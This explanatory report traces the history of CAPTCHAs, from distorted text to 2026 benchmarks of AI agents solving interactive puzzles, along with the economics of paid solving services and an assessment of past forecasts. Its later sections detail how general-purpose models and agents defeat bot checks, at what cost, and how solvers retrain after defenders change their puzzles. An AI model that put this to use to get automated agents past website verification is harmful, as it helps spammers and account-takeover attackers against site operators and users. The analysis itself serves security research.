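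For *p* = 43.5%, the chance of at least one success in five tries is about 94%. Sivakorn and Gottlieb offer this only as an illustration, because reCAPTCHA may require several correct answers from a visitor flagged as suspicious. They also think the live service grades answers more leniently than they did.

Leniency is hard to avoid with pictures, because people can disagree about whether a motorcycle includes its rider or whether a square counts if it contains only the edge of a tyre. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used one set of human answers as their key, so a person who judged these cases differently would also have lost marks. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, solved 95.5% of a sample of nine-picture challenges but only 50.5% of those using divided photographs, where most of its errors involved a few squares along a boundary. Baird and Popat had preferred text partly to avoid this ambiguity,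 and they were right about it. A designer who can't say exactly which squares are correct has to forgive small mistakes, which helps programs as much as people.

The questions also covered a narrow range. Five kinds of object (bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars) made up more than three-quarters of the 1,000 challenges that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected. This helped Plesner and colleagues, who could train a classifier on a fixed list, much as Yahoo's short dictionary had helped Mori and Malik. The narrow range matters less for the 2026 result, since CLIP and OWLv2 accept any word. Their success is better evidence of a general ability, though OWLv2 failed on all 24 of the divided photographs in which the target was a crosswalk, a flat pattern on the road.

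### Tests by ear

Blind visitors can't use a picture test, so many sites also offered an audio CAPTCHA, typically a voice reading digits over noise. A site with both versions is only as secure as the weaker one, because a bot can choose which to attempt. Programs could already pass audio tests in 2008, when Tam, Simsa, Hyde and von Ahn, one of the inventors of the CAPTCHA, reported success rates of up to 71% with standard machine-learning methods. Another team titled its paper *Decaptcha: Breaking 75% of eBay audio captchas*. Both rates are far above every threshold for a usable break. Audio designers faced the same limit as text designers, because more noise also makes the digits harder for people to hear. Users also have to play the whole recording before they can answer. General speech recognition later removed the need for specialised attacks, and Plesner and colleagues mention a free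 program that passes the recording to a commercial transcription service. They also note that reCAPTCHA limits how many audio challenges one user can solve, which slows down bots but also restricts blind users.

### Malik's prediction about shared ideas

In 2002 Malik expected the hardest CAPTCHA to be one in which users had to name the idea shared by very different pictures. Grid users are given the word and pick the pictures that match it, and Asirra always used the same two categories. Neither test required users to work out what the pictures had in common, so their defeat doesn't count against his forecast.

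The Asirra team thought objects would be harder for machines to recognise than text, while Baird and Popat had called it premature to assume this. Google's convolutional network reached near-perfect accuracy on reCAPTCHA's hardest text only two months before Sermanet's program, also a convolutional network, did so on cats and dogs. Two tests are a small sample, and cats and dogs are among the easier things to photograph, but on this evidence Baird and Popat's caution was justified.

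CLIP, a 2021 model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, can compare any picture with any word. In Malik's example, it would probably match the photograph and the painting of a woman with the word "woman". But the discarded clothes only imply a woman, and a solver would also have to think of the word without help. The average person did better than published programs on Bongard's drawings, which pose a similar problem, until early 2026.

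Malik was therefore probably right that this ability would come later than reading letters or naming objects, and about twenty years can fairly be called "a long time coming". The prediction can't be scored more exactly because he gave no date, and no large website seems to have used such a puzzle, so there is no break from which to measure the lag.

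## General-purpose models and interactive puzzles, 2023 to 2026

Most earlier attackers built a program for one kind of test, and Mori and Malik needed separate programs even for EZ-Gimpy and full Gimpy. Attackers therefore had to start over when a designer invented a different kind of puzzle.

From 2023, companies released vision-language models that could attempt puzzles they had not been built to solve. The user gives the model a picture of the puzzle and its printed instruction, and the model returns an answer. A model connected to software that lets it click, drag and type in a browser is called an *agent*, and it can also do tasks such as filling in forms for its user.

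In 2025, Xiwen Teoh and colleagues built Halligan, an early solver based on a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that Halligan solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 families of CAPTCHA without training for any of them. It took a median of 21.8 seconds and cost $2.40 per 100 solutions. The general solver of 2014 had also handled many designs without anyone rewriting it, but all of those designs used distorted text.

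### Twenty kinds of puzzle

In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced 225 puzzles of 20 types, modelled on commercial CAPTCHAs. The set excluded distorted text and simple photo labelling because existing programs could already solve those. In the puzzles, the visitor must, for example, click on icons in a given order, add up the numbers on several dice, or place a dot at the end of a winding path. Each agent worked in a real browser and attempted each type once.

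People passed 93.3% of the time. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, passed 40.0% of the time, and agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 25.0%. If each agent made 20 attempts, as the description implies, o3 passed only eight puzzles, and its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19% to 64%. That range is too wide to rank the agents reliably, but the gap between people and agents was real.

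All nine agents could pick out a named animal, but none passed any of nine other puzzle types, including the dice, ordered-icon and dot puzzles. In one failed attempt, o3 correctly wrote that the dot belonged at the end of the path, but it kept clicking near the middle of the picture.

o3's 40% pass rate is far above every threshold for calling a CAPTCHA broken, but its run cost $66.40, or more than $8 per pass. Few accounts are worth that much to a spammer, so the attack was not yet practical. Halligan was a much greater threat because it cost only 2.4 cents per solution.

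### Which types fell first

In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a cleaned-up version of the same collection that December. They dropped two puzzle types, leaving 18 types and 378 puzzles. Instead of using a browser, each model received the picture and the instruction and returned an answer, such as a number or a pair of coordinates.

A CAPTCHA type counted as broken if the models' average pass rate was above 40%, both with the original instructions and with clearer ones. Eleven types met that standard, one was borderline, and six stayed below 20%. On the broken types, GPT-5 cost less than ten cents per success.

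A 40% threshold is very generous to the designer, since reCAPTCHA's rule was 5%. GPT-5 solved the ordered-icon puzzle 10% of the time. That makes the puzzle "hard" here, but the same rate would have counted as a break in 2011, even without retries.

By December, three of the nine types that no agent had passed in May were broken, one was borderline, and four were still hard. Wang and colleagues had dropped the ninth. But two puzzles that o3 had passed in May, one about rotating an object and another about selecting patches of a picture, were among the six hard types in December. One attempt per type is too few to tell whether a model can solve it.

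Two worked examples raised GPT-5's pass rate on the rotation puzzle from 0% to 50%, so Wang and colleagues reclassified the puzzle as nearly broken. That left five hard types: ordered icons, the dot, the dice, the patches, and a puzzle that asks for the largest of several areas. On one dice puzzle, GPT-5 answered 92 when the right answer was 69. On the icon puzzles, it usually named the right order but gave positions that were off by 40 to 300 pixels.

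Wang and colleagues concluded that models had a structural weakness in precise location, ordering and counting, and they advised designers to exploit it. When they rebuilt the animal puzzle to do so, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%. The advice resembles Microsoft's bet on segmentation in 2005. Some of the evidence also has a simpler explanation than an inability to locate things. In the patch puzzle, GPT-5 mixed up two images, repeatedly describing a night-time street festival that was in the worked example but not in the picture it was supposed to search.

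### 98% on one family and 56% on another

The benchmark called Humanity's Last Line of Verification came out in June 2026. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models as agents on ten families of puzzles. These are the success rates of the best three on clean web pages, without distracting content around the puzzle:

| Puzzle family | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
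|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing patch | 98% | 73% | 97% |
| Slider | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| Pictures of a category | 98% | 73% | 98% |
| Jigsaw | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Photographed objects in order | 97% | 86% | 44% |
| Scrambled tiles | 97% | 54% | 37% |
| Logic and arithmetic | 96% | 68% | 74% |
| Rearranging a board | 63% | 88% | 62% |
| Icons in order | 56% | 28% | 25% |
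| Average | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

Two of the puzzle families involve nearly the same task, clicking on items in a given order. Opus scored 97% when the items were objects in natural images and 56% when they were icons. Gemini was 16 points behind Opus on average but 25 points ahead at rearranging a board. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company as Opus, read distorted text perfectly but never restored the scrambled tiles. A forecaster who knew only Opus's average of 90% could not have predicted its score on an eleventh family with any confidence.

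The scores were also sensitive to difficulty. On harder versions of five families, Opus averaged 62%, GPT-5.4 37% and Gemini 24%.

For eight families, Song and colleagues ran a further test that required both a correct answer and a record of clicks and drags consistent with someone solving the puzzle. Opus's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4's from 65.8% to 26.3%, and Gemini's from 71.3% to 45.0%, which moved Opus from first place to third. Opus's score on the scrambled tiles fell from 97% to 0%.

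This suggests that a website can learn more from how a visitor solves a puzzle than from the answer. But the tables compare only models, and the check would be useless if it also rejected many people. Song and colleagues tested general-purpose models, so the drop is weak evidence of how a program trained to pass such a check would perform.

### Why the scores do not form a trend

o3's 40.0% in May 2025 and Opus's 90.0% in June 2026 came from tests with different puzzles and different software connecting the models to them, so the scores don't show that agents more than doubled their success in a year. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much these differences matter, because it includes results for Opus 4.6 on several other sets of puzzles. It covers some of the types from Open CaptchaWorld and some from Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, a set that researchers had designed to defeat agents.

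| Test | Success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| HLL, clean pages, ten families | 90.0% |
| HLL with the record of actions checked, eight families | 23.8% |
| Open CaptchaWorld, 16 of 20 types | 23.3% |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, 15 of 27 types | 2.8% |

Opus, a leading model of 2026, scored lower on Open CaptchaWorld than o3 had a year earlier. Opus is very unlikely to have been the weaker model. The two teams used different software and slightly different selections of puzzles, and some models may decline to solve CAPTCHAs, which would count as a failure.

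*CaptchaAgent* (2026) describes agent software that raised the success rates of three older models on Open CaptchaWorld by 21 to 26 percentage points compared with a standard agent. The best result was 46.8%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low score is therefore evidence about a model used with particular software, and a designer who treats it as the limit of the model's ability repeats the mistake Asirra's designers made with their 60% figure.

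A CAPTCHA can be insecure even if a general-purpose model fails to solve it. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences tested a puzzle in which the visitor turns part of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of ten such puzzles, taking 67 seconds, and GPT-4o solved one. Random guessing would also have solved about one, since there were eight possible answers. A small script based on decades-old techniques solved all ten in 0.006 seconds each, so the puzzle was probably breakable long before anyone tried a language model on it.

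### The puzzles that designers backed

The Next-Gen puzzles came with the clearest prediction of this period. Liu, Luo and colleagues, largely the same team behind Open CaptchaWorld, introduced them in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026). The paper reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro now solved the animal puzzle every time. They also solved Bingo, a logic puzzle in which the player swaps two cells to complete a line, 80% to 90% of the time. Only two of the nine agents had passed Bingo the previous May.

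Their explanation was that such puzzles break down into short steps that a model can check one at a time. So they designed 27 new types that they thought would not break down this way, such as counting holes, assembling moving jigsaws and recognising shapes that are visible only in motion. They relied on what they called a "persistent" gap between people and agents. People passed 98.8% of the time, while the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of the time, apparently eight puzzles out of 135. Running it cost more than $3,000.

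The 5.9% is less impressive because they kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, failed more than 70% of that type's trial puzzles. The figure has the same weakness as PessimalPrint's trial on three OCR programs.

The protection lasted about seven months for many of the types. In September, UI-Venus-2, an agent with 27 billion parameters, solved 54.5% of the puzzles from 15 of the 27 types. Even if it had failed every puzzle of the other 12 types, it would have solved roughly 30% overall, well above any threshold for a break. Programs prepared specifically for CAPTCHAs, the older kind of attack, still had an advantage. UI-Venus-2's developers had trained it on CAPTCHAs, and the best general-purpose model they tested, Seed-2.0-Pro, solved 20.4%.

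Agents may still be unable to solve some of the 12 omitted types. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that several Next-Gen puzzles depend on animation or timing that screenshots can't capture. An agent that sees only still pictures will fail those puzzles however well it reasons. Developers could remove this obstacle by giving agents video, which seems much easier than giving them a cognitive ability they lack.

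COGNITION's prediction did only slightly better. Six months after the paper listed ordered icons among the types that would resist models, Opus solved HLL's version 56% of the time. The two puzzles aren't identical, but a website could hardly rely on either. HLL's version was still Opus's worst puzzle family, so COGNITION correctly identified where models were weak, but the weakness didn't keep them out as it had predicted.

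### The newest scores

TuringSpace, published on 20 November 2026, tests newer models. Ding and colleagues regard earlier CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved, so they built 125 puzzles that require spatial reasoning, such as moving a sofa around a corner or predicting where a ball will roll. The screenshots show every clue, and there is no time limit.

Three authors who hadn't helped build or review the puzzles solved 94.1% of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. People were also more consistent, solving 84.8% of the puzzles in all three versions, compared with 58.4% for Astra.

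These scores are for a medium amount of reasoning. At the highest setting, on one version of the 125 puzzles, Astra reached 83.2%, about 11 points below people, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 74.4%, up from 29.6% at its lowest setting. By the repeated-rounds calculation, a site would need 80 or 90 of these puzzles to tell Astra from a person with 95% reliability, which would take about three-quarters of an hour at half a minute each.

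Ding and colleagues also looked at why the best three models failed. In 57% of 380 failed attempts, the model had misread the screen. None of the failures on these puzzles came from clicking in the wrong place. Less than a year earlier, Wang and colleagues had expected designers to be able to rely on that weakness.

Ding and colleagues raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 1.6% to 33.1% by training it on 55,000 worked solutions. This may be the most important result for designers. The solutions took little effort to produce because the programs that make the puzzles also compute the answers. A true CAPTCHA's code is public, so its designer also gives attackers an unlimited supply of training material.

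Such training doesn't always carry over to other puzzles. A smaller version of UI-Venus-2 solved 47.6% of the Next-Gen selection but only 3.5% of TuringSpace. A designer can therefore still delay automated solvers with a truly new kind of puzzle, though probably not for long.

### How long a repair lasts

For most of the history of CAPTCHAs, a small change to the test was enough to stop a published attack until somebody revised the attacking program. Salman and Bicakci tested a solver that revises itself by continuing to learn from the image challenges it encounters, without human labelling.

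First they let the defender alter the pictures to fool one part of the solver. That part's accuracy dropped from 83% to zero, but retraining brought it back up to 65%. They then simulated a year in which the defender altered the pictures in a new way every month, and the solver recovered every time.

No repair in the simulation lasted longer than a month. Real websites might do better because they could switch to another kind of puzzle, whereas the simulated defender only made new alterations of the same sort. The recovery in the first test was also incomplete. But the result undermines the assumption that a bot that fails today will keep failing until a person fixes it. The lag between a repair and the next break used to include the weeks or months a researcher needed to notice the change and write new code.

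### What people find hard

In September 2026, Anthropic published a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5, a model capable of advanced security work, struggled with an image puzzle. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) identifies the model, and an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes the task as finding the shape that didn't match the others. Schneier compared this with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a browser game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles, and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe. Both stories could easily be true, given how much a single model's results vary between families in HLL.

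The transcript is one anecdote, but the benchmarks also show that a puzzle's difficulty for people is a poor guide to what machines will solve next. People passed only about three-quarters of reCAPTCHA's distorted text, and machines had very probably overtaken them by the end of 2013. Clicking on icons in order seems trivial by comparison. Luo and colleagues asked people to count the steps in each of their puzzles, and one person counted three for an ordered-icon puzzle, close to the collection's average of 2.94. Yet ordered icons remained hard for models after Bingo no longer was, and all three leading models in HLL still did worst on them.

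In TuringSpace, the order of difficulty for people was partly reversed for Astra. People did best at judging how objects in a scene are arranged (97.3%) and worst at imagining an object folded or turned (92.0%). Astra scored 72.0% on the first and 85.3% on the second. The human scores differ by only four puzzles out of 75, which could be chance, but there is no sign that the tasks harder for people were also harder for Astra.

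Part of the reason is that designers discard any puzzle that people often fail. Nearly all the remaining puzzles are easy for people, so small differences in how hard people find them could hardly predict much. Intuition about which easy tasks depend on a special human faculty hasn't worked well either, since the gap described as "persistent" didn't last long.

Two other questions would have been more useful to a forecaster. The first is whether the puzzle breaks down into steps that a program can check as it goes, which is how Liu and colleagues explained why Bingo was broken. The second is whether an attacker can generate practice puzzles with answers, and how much anyone would gain by training on them. Judged by the second question, most puzzles designed since 2025 look vulnerable, including those the best models still failed in November 2026.

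## Why broken CAPTCHAs stay in use

By the end of 2013, a Google program could very probably read reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text better than people could. About a decade later, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues checked 200 of the most popular websites for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) and found distorted-text CAPTCHAs on 14 of them. Websites can keep using a test for many years after machines can pass it, so even an accurate forecast of when machines will pass a test may not predict when websites will drop it.

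Picture puzzles have also stayed in use after programs could solve them. For *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues loaded the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found code from one of four large bot-detection services on 35,786 of them, or about one in ten. The true share of sites using these services is higher, because sites usually put the tests on sign-up and login pages. About two-thirds of the sites with this code used a version of reCAPTCHA that scores visitors in the background and shows no puzzle. But about 10,000 used reCAPTCHA's older version or its competitor hCaptcha, both of which can still show picture puzzles.

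Counts of the whole web are less reliable. Searles and colleagues cite a survey that implies about 14.8 million sites with reCAPTCHA, while *CAPTURE* (2025) gives 10.2 million. The lower figure could reflect a decline in use or a different way of counting.

### Predictions of the end

Most people who wrote that CAPTCHAs were finished gave no date, and many weren't predicting that websites would drop them. The security news site Krebs on Security (2010) called them "little more than a speed bump" for anyone creating fake accounts in bulk. In January 2012, the site predicted that CAPTCHAs would stay ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. That forecast has held up well, but it was only about whether CAPTCHAs work, and websites kept using them.

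Plesner and colleagues announced "the age beyond captchas" in 2024. In July 2026, Live Science still ran the headline *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (Sun, 2026). *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, an undated news article in Communications of the ACM, says that AI is "now rendering these digital gatekeepers obsolete". The evidence supports calling CAPTCHAs obsolete only in the sense that they no longer work, not in the sense that nobody uses them any more.

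Luis von Ahn made a more careful forecast in May 2024 in the Bloomberg podcast episode *Luis von Ahn Explains How Computers and Humans Learn From Each Other* (Odd Lots, 2024). He said the inventors of the CAPTCHA had known computers would catch up but "had no idea how long it was going to take", and he still didn't know. However, he "would not be surprised" if, in five to ten years, little was left that could quickly tell people from computers online. He stressed "quickly" because a test can take a visitor 30 seconds or a minute, but not an hour. It also has to work on a phone.

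His forecast covers 2029 to 2034. "I would not be surprised" could mean a probability of 20% or 60%, so nobody can use it to measure his calibration. He may have been too cautious about AI progress, since by November 2026 even puzzles designed to be hard for the best models could no longer quickly distinguish GPT-6 Astra from people.

Von Ahn went on to say that if computers can pass a test, it is not a great security mechanism "and it's not going to be used". This prediction is the weaker part of his argument, because some popular websites kept using distorted text for about ten years after machines had mastered it. The published transcript's headline, *Duolingo’s CEO on Language Learning, AI and the End of CAPTCHAs*, makes it sound like the main forecast, though.

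### Paying people to pass

To deter abuse, a website has to make abuse cost more than it earns. A CAPTCHA adds the price of the cheapest way past it, which for much of the history of CAPTCHAs was paying a person to solve it.

Udi Manber of Yahoo suspected in 2002 that some abusers were solving CAPTCHAs by hand. A CAPTCHA that no program could pass would not have stopped them, because one person can solve hundreds in a day. Manber told Robinson that "the real problem" was telling when many sign-ups came from the same person.

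By 2010 paid CAPTCHA solving had become an industry. For *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) posed as both customers and workers. Over about five months they sent CAPTCHAs from popular websites to eight solving services, which charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000. Seven of the eight got 86% to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The largest service solved at least 27 CAPTCHAs a second, which implies 400 to 500 people working at once.

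Competition quickly pushed down wages for solving CAPTCHAs. Advertisements offered up to $10 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs in 2007, $1.50 in mid-2008 and about $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

Suppose a spammer wants 1,000 email accounts and uses a service that charges $2 per 1,000 answers. If 70% of the answers are correct and arrive within the site's 30-second limit, the spammer needs about 1,430 answers, which cost $2.86, or slightly less if the service doesn't charge for wrong answers. Each account therefore costs less than a third of a cent.

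Motoyama and colleagues put the income from one spam message at roughly $0.00001, though they warn that this figure comes from a single study. At that rate, a spammer must send 286 messages from an account that cost $2.86 per 1,000 to break even, or 100 messages at the cheapest price of $1 per 1,000. If the site closes the accounts before then, the spammer loses money even though every CAPTCHA was solved.

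The same market also defeated Asirra, the cat-and-dog test. Microsoft put it on one of its own sites on 8 December 2009, and within six weeks a solving service was offering Asirra answers for $4 per 1,000. When Motoyama and colleagues tried this service, its workers solved 46.5% of the challenges, taking a median of 39 seconds. Golle's program was almost two years old by then, but spammers could buy answers instead of using it.

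### The price a machine has to beat

These prices also set a limit for programs. Suppose a program costs *F* to write and passes *N* challenges before the site changes its test. If each attempt costs *c* in computing and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a pass is

*F*/*N* + *c*/*p*.

A spammer who cares only about cost will use the program if this is less than the price of paying a person.

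Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to write, solves 30% of challenges and runs on free computing. To beat workers paid $0.50 per 1,000 solutions, it has to solve 20 million challenges, which takes about 67 million attempts. A program that never made a mistake but cost the same to write would also have to solve 20 million. It would get there faster, but if computing is free, greater accuracy doesn't change the price the program has to undercut.

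Accuracy affects how long a solving program keeps working. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failed attempts, and a drop in the overall pass rate could alert a site to an attack. When Motoyama and colleagues tested Wilkins's 2009 program, it passed about 18% of that year's reCAPTCHA challenges, compared with 5% under Wilkins's own stricter marking. reCAPTCHA changed its images within weeks. The owner of one solving service said he had tried using programs and called it "a big waste of time".

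In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues could reasonably write that careful designers had "largely won the war" against software, even though anyone could pay people to solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs for a dollar. They acknowledged that a technical breakthrough might change this.

General-purpose models are such a breakthrough in one respect, because an attacker doesn't have to write a new program for every test. *F* is therefore small, and a redesign destroys much less of the investment. Most of the remaining cost is *c*/*p*, the cost of running the model, which was still high in 2025.

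| Way of passing | Cost per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| Solving services, 2010 | $1 to $20 |
| Solving services, 2026 | $0.10 to $5 |
| Halligan, using GPT-4o, 2025 | $24 |
| GPT-5 on the puzzle types it broke, 2025 | under $100 |
| Browser agent using o3, 2025 | about $8,300 |

The services' prices are list prices, and the puzzles differ between rows, but the price gaps are large. Halligan cost nearly five times as much as the most expensive service that Ousat and colleagues list, so a spammer buying in bulk had no reason to switch to it. But the smaller, free models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb used against reCAPTCHA cost little more than the electricity to run a laptop.

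AI seems to have entered this market mostly through the existing services, which now combine people and programs. Ousat and colleagues cite research finding that AI solvers rival human workers at the main providers. In their own tests, the services passed puzzle-based CAPTCHAs every time. The customer sends a puzzle and gets an answer, and has little reason to care whether a person or a program solved it.

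### How people compare with published bots

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues recruited 1,400 people online to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. They compared the results with the best figures they could find for bots and suggested that bots can beat people on both speed and accuracy.

| Test | People: time | People: accuracy | Bots: time | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
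| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

The comparison is rougher than it looks. The figures for bots come from earlier papers, which tested other versions of these CAPTCHAs. For distorted text, the bots' speed and accuracy come from two different programs. The figures for people on distorted text show how often they agreed with each other, and these figures rise to between 73% and 93% if capitalization is ignored. The checkbox figures of 71% and 85% match the shares of participants whom Google let through without showing pictures, so they probably reflect how often Google suspected people of being bots rather than how often people made mistakes.

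A second study from the same year, *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), found by contrast that people solved reCAPTCHA's pictures faster and more accurately than the published bot. The researchers added reCAPTCHA to the page where members of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine, created accounts or recovered passwords. Over about 13 months, 3,625 people solved it 9,141 times without knowing they were in a study. They took 1.85 seconds on average for the checkbox and 10.4 seconds for the pictures, which they got right 93% of the time. The bot took 17.5 seconds for the pictures and got them right 85% of the time.

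These participants were mostly young people at a computing school, on a fast network, so they probably did better than the average visitor. In the online study, solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age. A smaller, newer test had similar results. *VIPER Strike* (2026) had ten university students and staff each attempt 100 visual reasoning puzzles from each of four providers. They averaged between 88% and 95% correct and took about seven or eight seconds per puzzle.

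So the claim that bots beat people at every CAPTCHA in use was too strong in 2023, at least for picture CAPTCHAs. This hardly matters to a website, though, because a bot that passes 85% of the time is far above any threshold for a usable break, even though students do better.

### Who pays for the test

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. The estimate assumes 100 million tests a day throughout, based on a figure from 2010, so it is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

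The cost of a single test is more reliable. The university users took 3.53 seconds on average across checkbox and picture tests. If their time is valued at $7.50 an hour, that comes to $7.35 per 1,000 tests, or about $22 per 1,000 for picture tests alone. An attacker can buy 1,000 solutions for between $0.10 and $5, so by this measure the test costs honest visitors more than it costs attackers.

Websites keep using broken CAPTCHAs partly because solving them takes up the visitor's time, not the website's, and the website notices only if visitors leave. In a follow-up to the online study, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) gave up before the end. Those asked to create accounts were more than twice as likely to give up as those who had agreed only to solve CAPTCHAs. But participants had to solve ten CAPTCHAs for very little money, while a customer buying a ticket solves one, so the dropout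 rate is a poor guide to lost sales.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik suspect that CAPTCHAs also stay in use because Google profits from the labelled pictures and from tracking cookies, small files that let a company recognise a browser again. Von Ahn agreed on the podcast that answers to picture puzzles probably help to train image recognition, which was the idea behind reCAPTCHA, so Google may have a motive for offering the service. But the paper's estimate of $888 billion for the cookies isn't credible, because it counts a new cookie worth $2.70 for each of 329 billion sessions, even when the same person solves several CAPTCHAs. Google's motive also doesn't explain why millions of websites use the service. Their owners probably use it because it is easy to install and they believe it stops some bots.

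### Does a broken test still stop crude bots?

Sites that keep using broken CAPTCHAs may be right to do so. Motoyama and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA deters spammers by raising their costs. A comment on an obscure blog may be worth less than a tenth of a cent to a spammer, in which case even a CAPTCHA that anyone can pay to have solved is enough. Checks such as a code sent by text message cost the site more and annoy visitors more, so it makes sense to use a CAPTCHA first and save those checks for suspicious cases.

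Searles, Prapty and Tsudik disagree, concluding that reCAPTCHA's second version offers "no real security" and that websites should abandon it. Their evidence shows that a determined attacker can get through, but not how many attackers would make the effort. To find out, someone would have to remove the CAPTCHA from part of a busy site and count the abuse, which none of these studies did. The early record is mixed. Abuse dropped sharply at AltaVista, where the test was new and no one had published a way to break it, but kept rising at Yahoo.

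CAPTCHAs seem to add too little friction to protect valuable accounts. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts used to sell for about $8 per 1,000, so Google's CAPTCHA was adding less than a cent to the price of each. After Google began sending text-message codes to suspicious sign-ups, the accounts became hard to buy at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the text-message codes provided most of the protection.

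The case for using a broken CAPTCHA as a filter has probably weakened since 2010, even for low-value targets, because getting past one now takes less skill. Ousat and colleagues report that freely available tools for trying stolen passwords include paid CAPTCHA solving as a standard feature. They also cite an analysis of 22 groups that break into accounts this way, in which 65% of attacks used solving services and traffic routed through home internet connections. A small blog can still reasonably use a broken CAPTCHA, but it would be a mistake for a bank to rely on one.

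### From ability to effect

Google introduced its picture-based reCAPTCHA in 2014, the year after its own network could reliably solve distorted text. A forecast in December 2013 that distorted text would soon fall out of use would have been right about Google, the largest provider, but about ten years too early for the 14 popular sites that still used it in the 2023 study. Google had a research team and a replacement ready, whereas a site whose old sign-up form caused no obvious trouble had little reason to change it.

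Forecasters can also expect an effect too late. Abusers were probably hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs by 2002, and by 2010 the solving industry could handle about a million a day. A forecaster in 2000 might have missed this by expecting CAPTCHAs to prevent mass sign-ups until machines learned to read warped letters. Human solvers were already so cheap that when machines later overtook people at reading distorted text, they could save an attacker at most a fraction of a cent per account, which can't have changed the economics of spam very much.

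To forecast the effect of a new AI ability, it helps to know what the task already costs without AI. If the existing method is nearly free, even superhuman performance may change little until AI is cheaper still. It also matters whether the people who would have to respond are harmed if they don't. Website owners, who would have had to replace broken CAPTCHAs, mostly weren't harmed by keeping them.

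However, the ten-year delay would be a poor base rate for other kinds of work, because few jobs pay as little as solving CAPTCHAs. In January 2010, the 100 best-paid workers at one solving service earned an average of about $47 a month. Where the alternative is a specialist who charges $100 an hour, even an expensive model can be cheaper as soon as it can do the task, so the ability could have an effect much sooner than it did with CAPTCHAs.

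## How the forecasts scored, and how expert forecasts of AI compare

Between 1950 and 2026, designers, attackers and commentators made at least 15 forecasts about how well machines would imitate people or get past tests meant to stop them, and about what would follow. In the table, "too slow" means events moved faster than the forecaster expected, and "too fast" means the opposite. The lag is usually the time from the forecast to the result that settled it.

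| Forecast | Who and when | Threshold | Outcome | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will often pass for people in conversation by about 2000 | Turing, 1950 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time | Not reached by 2002 | Over 50 years | Too fast |
| PessimalPrint will resist attack "for many years" | Baird and colleagues, 2002 | None | No known attack | None | Untestable |
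| EZ-Gimpy will be fairly easy to break | Malik, April 2002 | None | A program passed over 80% of the time | 5 months | Right |
| Machines will eventually solve all such problems | Blum, 2002 | None | No outcome could refute it | None | Untestable |
| A lasting test based on characters will be hard to make | Malik, November 2002 | None | One team broke 13 of 15 popular tests by 2011 | Up to 9 years | Right |
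| Programs will take a long time to name the idea that unlike pictures share | Malik, November 2002 | Matching people | A program passed the human average on Bongard's drawings in 2026 | About 23 years | Right |
| Tests will have to get harder as computers improve | Garfinkel, 2003 | None | They did, until making them harder stopped working | About 10 years | Right |
| Programs will find it extremely hard to locate the characters | Microsoft team, 2005 | 0.01% of attempts | About 61% on Hotmail's test | 2 years | Too slow |
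| Programs won't sort Asirra's photographs well without a significant advance | Elson and colleagues, 2007 | 60% of photographs | 82.7% | 5 months | Too slow |
| Crowded letters will become more robust, and no single attack will work on all text tests | Yan and El Ahmad, 2008 | None | One solver beat every deployed test that its authors tried | 6 years | Too slow |
| CAPTCHAs won't stop automated sign-ups while people solve them for pennies | Krebs on Security, 2012 | None | Still true in 2026 | 14 years so far | Right |
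| Little may be left that quickly tells people from computers | Von Ahn, 2024 | None | Even puzzles built to be hard no longer do so quickly | Due 2029 to 2034 | Open |
| Nobody will use a test that computers can pass | Von Ahn, 2024 | None | Popular sites kept distorted text long after machines mastered it | About 10 years | Too fast |
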